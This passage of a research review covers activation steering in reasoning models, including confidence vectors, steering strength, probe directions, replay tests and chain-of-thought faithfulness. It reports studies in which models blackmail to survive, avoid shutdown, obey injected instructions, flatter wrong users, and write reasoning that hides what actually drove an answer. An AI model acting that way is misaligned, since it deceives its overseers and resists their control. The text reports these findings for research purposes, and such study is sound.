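These results show that the vectors can change how often the behaviors appear, but Venhoff and colleagues did not report whether the answers stayed correct. They used GPT-4o to label the behaviors and acknowledge that it produced both false positives and false negatives. They also limited responses to 1,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics experiments. All three models were distilled, so the vectors might work differently in models trained by reinforcement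 learning.

### Steering where the model decides whether to stop

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied much longer traces and a more specific decision. They looked at answer proposals, which are sentences where the model states an answer and could plausibly stop reasoning. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek model) on tasks from five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

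The model proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but in about 87 percent of traces it proposed the same answer every time. After a proposal other than the last, the next word was "Wait", "But" or a similar backtracking word 52 to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 2 percent after the last proposal.

Cheng and colleagues built a confidence vector and a commitment vector. To measure confidence, they cut the trace after a proposal, added a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the digits. The confidence vector is the average activation for high-confidence proposals minus the average for low-confidence ones. The commitment vector is the average activation for final proposals minus the average for earlier ones.

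Each test added or subtracted a vector in the activations at a single token, either at the end of a proposal or at the end of the confidence question. The table shows the difference between the results of adding and subtracting the vector.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence vector | Backtracking probability, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector |
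|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector, which was built from examples of that decision. But the commitment vector had little effect on stated confidence. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122.

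Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect because an output may depend on several parts of an activation. For a small push, the change in an output is roughly:

change = α (v · g)

Suppose the gradient for backtracking is (−1, −1) and the gradient for stated confidence is (1, 0). A confidence vector of (1, 0) lowers backtracking by α and raises stated confidence by α. A commitment vector of (0, 1) also lowers backtracking by α but leaves stated confidence unchanged.

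The words linked to each vector fit this account. In Olmo 3, the logit lens linked the confidence vector to words like "flawless" and "questionable", and the commitment vector to "However", "Therefore" and the marker that ends the reasoning. So the commitment vector may act more directly on the next word, while the confidence vector changes something that affects whether the model continues.

Position in the trace explains little of the confidence vector's effect on backtracking. Confidence tends to rise over a trace, so the vector could have encoded only how far the model had got. To check this, Cheng and colleagues built a new vector from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. The matching removed 83 percent of the difference in position, but the new vector kept 89 percent of the original effect.

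### Choosing the tokens

Steering at one token disturbs the model least and works well if the relevant decision happens there. Steering three models toward confidence once, when they proposed an answer, made them 10 to 26 percentage points more likely to end their reasoning within 128 tokens. Inserting a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" raised that probability more, by 16 to 44 points, but the vector was better at preventing immediate backtracking.

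Steering at every token after a proposal has a more lasting effect. With the best strength for each model, adding the confidence vector after an earlier proposal shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, while subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in either direction, but adding the vector also made the models slightly less likely to correct a wrong proposal.

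Both methods require knowing where the proposals are. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to find them in finished traces, which isn't possible while a trace is still being written. They therefore also tried steering at every token from the start at a low strength, and, as an alternative, starting to steer only after the model had written 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
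|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek distilled | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model too confident at steps where it should have backtracked. Delaying steering probably helps with this, but most short traces then end before steering begins, which alone would reduce both the savings and the harm. Of the average accuracy losses in the table, only Olmo 3's loss from early steering is clearly larger than sampling error.

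Steering at regular points is a compromise between steering one token and steering all of them. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes a method that steers only at the last token of each reasoning step. It removes the part of that token's activation that lies along the steering direction, then rescales the result to the activation's original length. If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), removing that part leaves (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The method has no steering strength to tune, but it can only suppress a behavior.

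### Choosing the strength

For methods that add a vector, the strength α is easier to interpret when expressed as a fraction of the typical activation length. Cheng and colleagues define α this way, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation at that layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the largest α that doesn't clearly break the output. It then recommends searching below that value for the α that produces the most of the desired concept without making the model's predictions worse by more than a chosen amount.

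The same paper gives two signs that the limit has been passed. The probabilities may concentrate on a few tokens, which in practice can produce endless repetition, or the output may no longer depend on the prompt. In a reasoning model, signs of damage can also include a trace that runs to the length limit, an answer that a program can't parse, or lower accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues found that this can happen abruptly in Qwen3. They steered at every token after a proposal and compared each continuation with an unsteered one.

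| α | Length, confidence vector | Accuracy, confidence vector | Length, commitment vector | Accuracy, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +14,380 tokens | −41.2 points | +22,967 tokens | −18.9 points |
| −0.25 | +1,250 | −0.7 | +532 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | −148 | −0.1 | −92 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | −313 | −0.6 | −198 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −223 | −3.2 | −714 | −20.0 |
| 0.75 | +1,380 | −13.6 | +1,953 | −64.2 |

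At low strengths, adding either vector shortens the trace, as expected. At 0.75 the traces get longer again, because the model often fails to finish and runs toward the limit of 32,768 tokens. The commitment vector at 0.5 shortens the traces most but lowers accuracy by 20 points, so it would look like the best setting to anyone who measured only length.

A steering strength that is safe for one model may be harmful in another. Applying the confidence vector at a strength of 0.75 lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 13.6 points but Olmo 3's by only 0.6. The safe strength also depends on how many tokens the steering affects. Cheng and colleagues could usually use a strength of 1 when they steered a single token, but they chose 0.1 when they steered the whole trace.

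### Why a direction that reads well may not steer

It is tempting to skip the averages and steer along the weights of a good probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this with a series of directions that runs from a good probe at one end to the difference between averages at the other:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is an adjustable constant. A small λ gives more weight to entries that vary little within a class, which helps the probe separate the classes. With a large λ, w points in almost the same direction as Δμ.

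Suppose a property raises the first entry of an activation by 2 and the second by 1. Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. The best probe divides each difference by that entry's variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the less noisy second entry. If the scores are normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the plain difference (2, 1).

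The probe's direction and the plain difference have a cosine of 0.55. If the model's behavior responds only to movement along the plain difference, a push along the probe's direction will be 55 percent as effective as an equally long push along the difference, even though the probe's direction makes the better probe.

The paper found this pattern for truthfulness in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted every push to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probing directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but steering with directions near them was only 21 to 64 percent as effective as steering with the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probing direction steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction between the two did better than either, though how much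 better depended on which texts the researchers used.

For both concepts in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probing direction was. The experiments measured only short-term changes in the probabilities of words and answers, so they don't show how large the gap is over a long trace.

A vector can also steer well but be a poor probe. Ward and colleagues' vector reliably induced backtracking, but activations had a positive component along it in many places where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without one. They suggest that the vector is one of several signals that together determine whether the model backtracks.

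A probe's direction may also fail to steer the model because the probe detects a consequence of good or bad reasoning that later computation doesn't use. Changing that consequence wouldn't change the reasoning, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge doesn't add fuel. This may be why steering didn't help the model solve more ChainSearch puzzles.

### Detecting errors without being able to fix them

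In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 100 competition math problems to predict whether a solution would be wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on complete solutions to new problems. It reached 0.79 from the first step alone, compared with 0.59 for a word-frequency classifier given the same step.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors early and conceals them. But the activations after the first step also contain information about the question, which the word-frequency classifier was not given, so the probe's predictions may partly reflect how hard the problem is. The 0.79 score is also uncertain because it comes from 89 solutions, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. On the same 89 solutions, the score for the full solution was 0.80 rather than 0.95.

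They then tried to improve the model's answers by subtracting the error direction while it was writing. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53 percent to at most 56 percent, and the strongest setting lowered it to 47 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version gained at most 4 points.

In another test, they generated 12 solutions to each problem and had the probe choose the one least likely to be wrong.

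| Way of choosing among 12 solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| A correct solution whenever there is one | 88% | 91% |

Steering can't explain this failure, because choosing a finished solution doesn't change any activations. A probe that recognized errors in individual solutions should have chosen much better, which suggests that much of the probe's success comes from recognizing hard problems. There is some evidence that it also detects errors in individual solutions, since wrong solutions usually got higher error scores than correct solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues didn't find this in the one reasoning model they tested, a distilled DeepSeek model, but they had only 14 suitable problems for that model.

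Their strongest intervention was activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another. They took a correct solution and mixed its activations into a new attempt at the same problem:

h' = (1 − α) h_wrong + α h_correct

With equal parts of each, accuracy fell from 65 percent to zero in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 33 to 7 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues describe the output as incoherent and conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

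The experiment doesn't isolate the error signal, though, because patching changes everything the activation represents, including the current word and the position in the calculation. Two solutions to the same problem use different words, so mixing their activations can blend the activation for "therefore" with the one for "7". Complete replacement left the smaller model with 35 percent accuracy, but it did less damage than an even mixture, which suggests that the mixing itself was a problem.

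Subtracting only the error direction is a more specific test. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on these problems from 33 to 47 percent. All the accuracies reported for that model are consistent with a set of 15 problems, so the gain was probably two problems. Yuan and colleagues have good evidence that their interventions don't reliably fix errors, but much weaker evidence that the signal has no causal role.

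### Choosing sentences instead of adding vectors

A probe can guide the model even if its direction has no effect on behavior. In Future Probe Controlled Generation, a method from Kortukov and colleagues, the model writes ten candidates for each new sentence. A small neural probe uses the activation at the end of each candidate to predict how likely the behavior is to appear later. The method keeps the candidate with the highest predicted likelihood, or the lowest to prevent the behavior.

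The table shows how often each behavior occurred in two of the four models with steering meant to reduce it, with no steering, and with steering meant to increase it.

| Behavior | DeepSeek distilled 8B: reduced / normal / increased | gpt-oss-20b: reduced / normal / increased |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a smaller, immediate reward | 5% / 46% / 89% | 10% / 24% / 60% |
| Seeking wealth | 15% / 43% / 81% | 6% / 8% / 25% |
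| Preferring to avoid shutdown | 23% / 47% / 78% | 35% / 52% / 63% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 29% / 70% / 90% | 3% / 16% / 43% |
| Obeying an injected instruction | 28% / 62% / 82% | 58% / 85% / 94% |
| Siding with a user who is wrong | 14% / 70% / 94% | 43% / 59% / 87% |

Kortukov and colleagues compared choosing sentences with adding a vector at every token. They considered only vector strengths at which fewer than 10 percent of answers became unparseable. In the DeepSeek model, choosing sentences had a larger effect on three behaviors, a similar effect on one and a slightly smaller effect on two. In gpt-oss-20b, adding vectors worked better for three behaviors but broke nearly all the output for the other three. In the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, adding vectors usually had the larger effect.

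Choosing sentences damaged the writing less than adding vectors did. Kortukov and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. In the DeepSeek model, adding vectors raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, while choosing sentences raised it in one. Much of this advantage is built into the method, because the model wrote every candidate sentence without interference.

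However, 18 percent of answers were unparseable when the method increased wealth-seeking in gpt-oss-20b, and 15 percent were when it made the DeepSeek model side with users more often. An added vector with the same problem would have been disqualified from the comparison.

The comparison may also understate what added vectors can do. Kortukov and colleagues built their vectors from finished answers, which their own probe results suggest are a poor source for influencing a later decision. The smallest strength they tried was 0.5 times the length of the mean activation. Cheng and colleagues measure strength almost the same way, and steering whole continuations at 0.5 damaged some of their models. Using a vector built from the ends of reasoning sentences, at strengths of 0.1 to 0.25, would make the comparison much fairer and might not break gpt-oss-20b.

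The main drawback of choosing sentences is that the model writes about ten times as much text as it keeps. Kortukov and colleagues found that even two candidates per sentence changed behavior substantially, so the method can work with much less extra text. It also can only select from what the model writes. If only one sentence in 100 would lead toward the desired behavior, ten candidates will include such a sentence less than 10 percent of the time. Adding a steering vector can make such a sentence more likely, so combining a weak vector with a choice among candidates might work better than either method alone.

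## Telling whether steering changed the reasoning, the answer or only the wording

A steering vector can change an answer by changing the argument that leads to it, or by acting only on the few tokens in which the model states its choice. It can also make a trace read quite differently without affecting the answer. Finding out what happened means asking four questions:

1. Did the answer change, and by more than it would under a random push of the same size?
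2. Did the change pass through the written text?
3. Does the text support the new answer?
4. Does the text disclose what caused the new answer?

Answering yes to one question doesn't answer the others. For example, a vector might lead a model to assert a false claim and then reason correctly from it. The written reasoning would show the change and support the new answer, but a reader couldn't tell that a vector was involved.

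### Replaying the steered text

Researchers can copy a trace exactly, so they can test whether steering changed the answer through the trace's text. The test takes five runs on the same questions. In this invented example, steering makes a model more likely to give answer B.

| Run | Text before the answer | Steering | Chance of answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Written without steering | None | 10% |
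| Steered | Written under steering | At every token | 60% |
| Random | Written under a random vector of equal length | Random vector at every token | 10% |
| Replay | Copied from the steered run | None | 50% |
| Answer only | Copied from the unsteered run | Only while the model answers | 15% |

Steering raised the chance of B by 50 points. The random vector didn't raise it at all, so general disturbance can't explain the change. The last two runs split the 50 points into parts:

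through the text = replay − unsteered = 50 − 10 = 40

direct = answer only − unsteered = 15 − 10 = 5

needing both = 50 − 40 − 5 = 5

The final 5 points appear only when the steered text and steering at the answer occur together. This could happen if a vector changes how much the model relies on what it has written. For example, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that adding a vector at a reasoning step that contained errors could make a model follow the errors to a wrong answer, and that subtracting the vector could make the model disregard the step.

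Small parts of the total effect are hard to measure. With 400 independent runs per condition, the direct effect of 5 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The part that needs both combines four estimates, so its standard error is about 4.2 points. Reducing that error to 2.5 points would take about 1,100 runs per condition.

In the replay, the model must recompute its activations from the copied text. Inference software normally stores results from earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. If the experimenter keeps the stored results from the steered run, the vector can affect the answer by a route other than the text. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran a comparison close to the replay test, between steering only during the reasoning and steering throughout the response. This doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the answer can still draw on steered activations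 from the reasoning.

The answer-only run has the opposite gap, because it leaves out any influence that steered activations in the trace have on the answer. In the example, that influence would be counted in the 5 points that seem to need both. A sixth run could isolate the influence by steering the model while it rereads the original text and then answers.

The experimenter also has to decide where to cut the text. If the steered trace already says "so the answer is B", the replay will nearly always produce B, so a cut before the trace states an answer reveals more. Several cut points are better than one, and some should come before the commitment boundary. After the cut, the model can either answer immediately or keep reasoning, and the results may differ greatly. When Zhou and colleagues inserted false self-corrections, most answers became wrong if the model had to answer immediately,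 but it nearly always recovered if it could keep reasoning.

Replay can also help identify a change that is only in the wording. If the steered traces sound more hesitant but replaying them leaves B at 10 percent, the new wording had no effect on this answer. The result would be the same if the vector changed reasoning that the answer didn't depend on, so someone would still have to compare the arguments in the two sets of traces.

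### Text the model would not have written

A replayed trace is off-policy for the unsteered model, which might not have written it. Macar and colleagues show that this matters in their blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts had little effect, as did similar sentences from other models or from the same model in other contexts. But some similar sentences that the model generated at that exact point in the trace eliminated the behavior.

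Part of the reason is that the model often continued as if a foreign sentence weren't there. In the blackmail scenario, this happened with 24.5 percent of handwritten sentences and 27.6 percent of the model's own sentences from other contexts, but only 11.4 percent of those it generated on the spot. The share of insertions that immediately changed the model's plan was similar for all three kinds, between 62 and 67 percent, so much of the difference in final outcomes seems to arise later in the trace.

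Steered text probably falls between these cases, since the same model wrote it but with altered activations. If some of the text is so out of place that the unsteered model doesn't follow it, replay will understate how much of the steering effect came through the text, and the 40 points in the example would be too low. An experimenter can measure the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, which may be high when steering is mild.

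Replay may work despite this, since the traces that Macar and colleagues copied into prompts without the professor's hint still favored the hinted answer. The hint's effects on the text could be as slight as "Wait" appearing 30 percent less often.

Finding which sentence caused an effect is harder, because a model may restate an idea after it is deleted. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, statements like "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. So even if a steered trace is full of dramatic statements about survival, a plainer sentence about what to do next might have caused the outcome.

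A trace and its answer can agree even when the answer doesn't depend on the trace. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a structured intermediate step, such as a grading checklist, from which a fixed rule determines the final answer. They edited the step and asked for the answer again. On a task about predicting a program's output, the largest Qwen3 model's answers matched its own record of the program's variables in 74 percent of cases. After the researchers changed one value in the record, its answers matched the edited record in only 17 percent.

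The model could still see the program, so it may have worked out the answer again and ignored the altered value. If so, the earlier agreement was poor evidence that the answer came from the record. Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so these results may not apply to long reasoning. The problem also largely disappeared when an external tool derived the answer from the intermediate step, so some failures probably occurred because the model had trouble applying the rule.

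### Steering toward an answer that was readable in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso examined what happens to the written reasoning when steering changes an answer. Their main experiments used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of which is a reasoning model. The models wrote a short explanation before answering each yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

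Cox and colleagues built a probe from activations at the last token before the explanation, subtracting the average for eventual "no" answers from the average for eventual "yes" answers. In separate tests on 50 correct responses per model and task, they replaced the explanation with dots or with a misleading version. The table shows the ranges across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before the explanation | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading text |
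|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4 percent on that task without an explanation and 89.6 percent with one. This suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

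A model's answer can still change even when a probe can predict it in advance. On anachronism questions, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely answered differently without an explanation. Yet misleading text changed the answer more than half the time in every model. The models seem to have started with a strong leaning that the text could override.

Cox and colleagues then added the direction at every token after the prompt, trying strengths from 2 to 20. In every combination of model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random orthogonal vectors of the same length. The difference was greatest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random vectors had less effect on them.

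The random vectors' flip rate generally leveled off at around 50 percent, which is what guessing would produce on a balanced yes/no task. A steering method that flips 45 percent of answers may therefore have only damaged the model. High strengths also produced many answers that a program couldn't parse, which ended most of the tests early.

To find out whether the text supported the new answers, Cox and colleagues took the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether every premise was true and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

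| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then used this to reach the answer it was being steered toward. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

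The paper emphasizes these two patterns, but they were in the minority in a random sample of 200 traces that the judge classified twice. On the first pass, the judge labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and 5 as sound. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger, so steering probably impaired the model in many of these traces rather than leading it to argue skillfully for a new answer.

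The labels are also somewhat unstable. The second pass gave the same label to 81.5 percent of the traces, but it relabeled as hallucinations 24 of the 87 traces first labeled as confabulation or non-entailment. Some premises are debatable as well. The judge counted a comparison between "telling on people" and whistleblowing as a factual error, although many people would consider it a matter of opinion.

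Cox and colleagues argue that the confabulated traces are too coherent to come from a general breakdown. They also argue that when the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, this is evidence that the model reached it by a route that bypasses the text. Both arguments are reasonable, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they steered the answer tokens as well as the explanation. In the limes example, the vector may only have pushed the model toward the word "No" at the end, without changing any earlier leaning toward an answer.

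Replaying the traces to an unsteered model would help here. If the model reads that Messi is a basketball player, it will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. If it reads the correct statement about limes, it will probably give the right answer. Replaying confabulated traces should therefore reproduce much more of the steering effect than replaying non-entailing ones. Cox and colleagues could test this with the traces they already have.

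Cox and colleagues got quite different results for a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe predicted answers in advance with an AUROC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped a negligible share of answers compared with random vectors. They suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer in the trace. A simpler possibility is that a direction taken from the end of the prompt doesn't work well on the tokens of a long trace. Results from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

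In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered other reasoning models along the direction of a probe that predicted whether a model would call an external tool. Steering flipped the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. It also made the models deliberate for longer, and when the decision flipped, the models often rationalized the new choice in their traces. Choosing whether to use a tool may be easier to steer than answering a factual question, because a model can often find a plausible argument for either choice.

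### When the model corrects a steered trace

A model may also recover from steering partway through. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five chat models toward irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 practical questions. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate probability while a vector steered it toward the topic of body positions. It described standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

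Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4 percent of steered responses, and it both restarted and improved in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models did both in less than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts in some way. Llama-3.3-70B isn't a reasoning model, and a model trained to backtrack might recover much more often.

Self-correction under steering does not by itself show that the model detects the vector, because an unsteered model also corrects itself when it continues the same off-topic text. In a form of replay, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses into an unsteered model and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the copied text, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same source questions.

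The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a correction, without the model detecting the steering vector. Steering also made the corrections less successful. About 95 percent of them improved the response with steering off, compared with about 50 percent with it on.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stays on topic after a correction while the vector is still pushing it off topic. They compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes, using a language model to score the text for relevance.

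| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no helpful text beforehand | 8.7 |
| Steered, after an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| Steered, after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounted for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from something more useful in the correction's wording, from internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or both.

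The choice of episodes could also explain some of the difference. An episode counts only if the model's last attempt scored higher than its first, so the corrected text comes from successful recoveries, while the continuations after an on-topic passage include failures. A fairer comparison would include every attempted correction.

There is better evidence that internal features contribute to the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. When they set these to zero, the share of responses that restarted and improved fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, whereas zeroing comparable random features raised it slightly. The 26 features may still be responding to the off-topic text rather than to the vector itself.

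Replay can underestimate the effect that the copied text had in the original run. If the unsteered model keeps reasoning after that point, it may correct the text more often than the steered model did. Forcing an answer where the copied text ends avoids this problem, but it also removes corrections that the model would have made anyway.

### Confidence and the rule for acting on it

Researchers can also ask which internal quantity an intervention changed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for a model's decision to answer a question or abstain. They steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The model responded without a chain of thought.

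The steering vector was the average activation on 25 high-confidence questions minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5 percent under the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0 percent under the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Per 100 questions, the model therefore went from about 20 right and 14 wrong answers to about 50 right and 43 wrong.

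Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether steering changed the model's confidence or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate quantity:

effect through the quantity = a × b

Here a is how much steering changes the quantity, and b is how much the quantity changes the outcome when steering is held fixed. For confidence, a was 0.11 and b was −5.15. Their product, calculated before rounding a and b, was −0.55. The total effect was −0.82, so confidence accounted for 67.1 percent of it. Changes in the rule accounted for another 26.2 percent.

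These percentages are less informative than they look, because adding the leftover direct effect of −0.32 (39 percent of the total) brings the three parts to well over 100 percent. Kumaran and colleagues explain that the parts needn't sum to exactly 100 percent because the model for a yes/no outcome isn't linear.

The bigger problem is the measure of confidence, which is the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so this change, together with the original gap, determines whether it abstained. Finding that the effect passes through this measure therefore shows little more than that the model abstains when abstaining is its most probable option. The large change in abstention is good evidence that the vector affects the decision, but the evidence for how that effect splits between confidence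 and the rule is much weaker.

A mediation analysis of confidence has to rely on measured correlations, unless researchers can change the confidence without changing anything else. The replay test avoids this problem because its intermediate quantity is text, which the experimenter can copy into an unsteered run. But replay can only show the effects of steering that pass through the text, so it couldn't help with a model that answers in a single token.

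### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

When a steered trace supports one answer and the model gives another, the vector may not be the cause, because the same mismatch occurs without steering. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers for eight rounds, using expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers. In one case, after the user asked only "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B's trace again reached answer C, but its response gave D.

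Li and colleagues looked at the first round in which a correct answer became wrong. With Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, the trace still supported the correct answer in 50.7 percent of 67 such cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0 percent of 40 cases on MMLU-Pro. With thinking off, the written response supported the correct answer in 12.8 and 14.6 percent, respectively. The rate was 32 percent on grade-school word problems, where the last step of the calculation is usually the answer.

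They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but thinking also made the model much less likely to change its answer. It did so on 12.0 percent of the general-knowledge questions with thinking on and 30.1 percent with thinking off. Multiplying the rates suggests that the model reasoned correctly but answered wrongly on about 6 in 100 questions with thinking and 4 in 100 without. Cases where the reasoning was also wrong or unclear fell much more with thinking, from about 26 in 100 to 6, so most of the difference in percentages comes from thinking preventing these other failures.

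The labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched traces and extracted the same answer from 86, a different answer from one, and no clear conclusion from 13. The evidence from other reasoning models is weaker. With gpt-oss-20b, the trace still supported the correct answer in 12 of 14 cases on general-knowledge questions and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro.

Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the possible answers just after the trace. In 84 percent of the mismatched cases, the correct option was the most likely, with an average probability of 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the correct answer before the model writes it. But a model samples its next token from these probabilities, so nothing can override the answer at that point. Either sampling picked an unlikely option, or the model was in a different context when it actually answered. Since they selected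 cases with wrong answers, chance could explain some of the mismatches.

They then tried to repair the mismatches by having the model answer again in line with its trace. On the general-knowledge questions, the repair harmed 56 percent of the cases in which it was applied and corrected only 13 percent. Their explanation is that a model under pressure also discusses the user's wrong suggestion in its trace, and may adopt that suggestion when it answers again. A replayed steered trace could be ambiguous in the same way if it supports one option but repeatedly mentions another.

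Researchers running steering experiments need to measure how often traces and answers disagree without steering. If they disagree in 6 percent of unsteered runs and 8 percent of steered ones, steering accounts for only about 2 percentage points. Cox and colleagues classified only steered traces with wrong answers, so we don't know how often their models made the same kinds of mistake without steering.

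### Why text that carries the answer can still be unfaithful

A trace may be unfaithful even if the replay test shows that its text carries nearly all of a steering effect and the text fully supports the new answer. This is because the vector produced the reasoning and the trace doesn't mention it. In the Messi example, the false premise probably led to the answer. A reader could identify the premise as the immediate cause, but couldn't learn from the trace why the model wrote it.

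This standard is arguably too strict, because a trace can leave out a cause without being fabricated, as Zaman and Srivastava point out about hints. Whether the trace is called "unfaithful" matters less than what a reader could detect. A reader could catch the claim about Messi by checking facts and the conclusion about limes by checking logic. Neither check would reveal a problem if the vector only changed which true considerations the model mentioned.

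Cox and colleagues' classification doesn't include that last case. Under their scheme, sound reasoning shouldn't occur after successful steering, which makes sense when the model is steered to a wrong answer on a question with one correct answer. But many real decisions can go either way, and a steered model could defend either choice with accurate statements and valid reasoning.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern without steering. They gave Qwen3-8B the same resume under names typical of different ethnic and gender groups and had it decide whether to interview the candidate. Across eight resumes, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. Some of the most influential sentences described the candidate as overqualified. Model outputs almost never mention a candidate's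 name as a factor in the decision.

This figure is uncertain, because it comes from a statistical model and the result was significant for only five of the eight resumes. Macar and colleagues had also chosen resumes on which the decisions varied. But the result shows how a trace can carry an influence through ordinary reasons that each look acceptable. A reader would need to compare many traces to notice that the model raised certain objections more often for some names.

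A steering vector is even harder for a model to disclose than a name or a hint, because it doesn't appear in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes detect changes to their activations, so disclosure may be possible. But when Llama wrote in their own experiment that it had made a mistake, it acknowledged the off-topic text without disclosing the vector that caused it.

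A model can at least read a planted hint. Researchers have tried to steer models toward mentioning such hints, for example in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

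## Steering what a model admits in its reasoning

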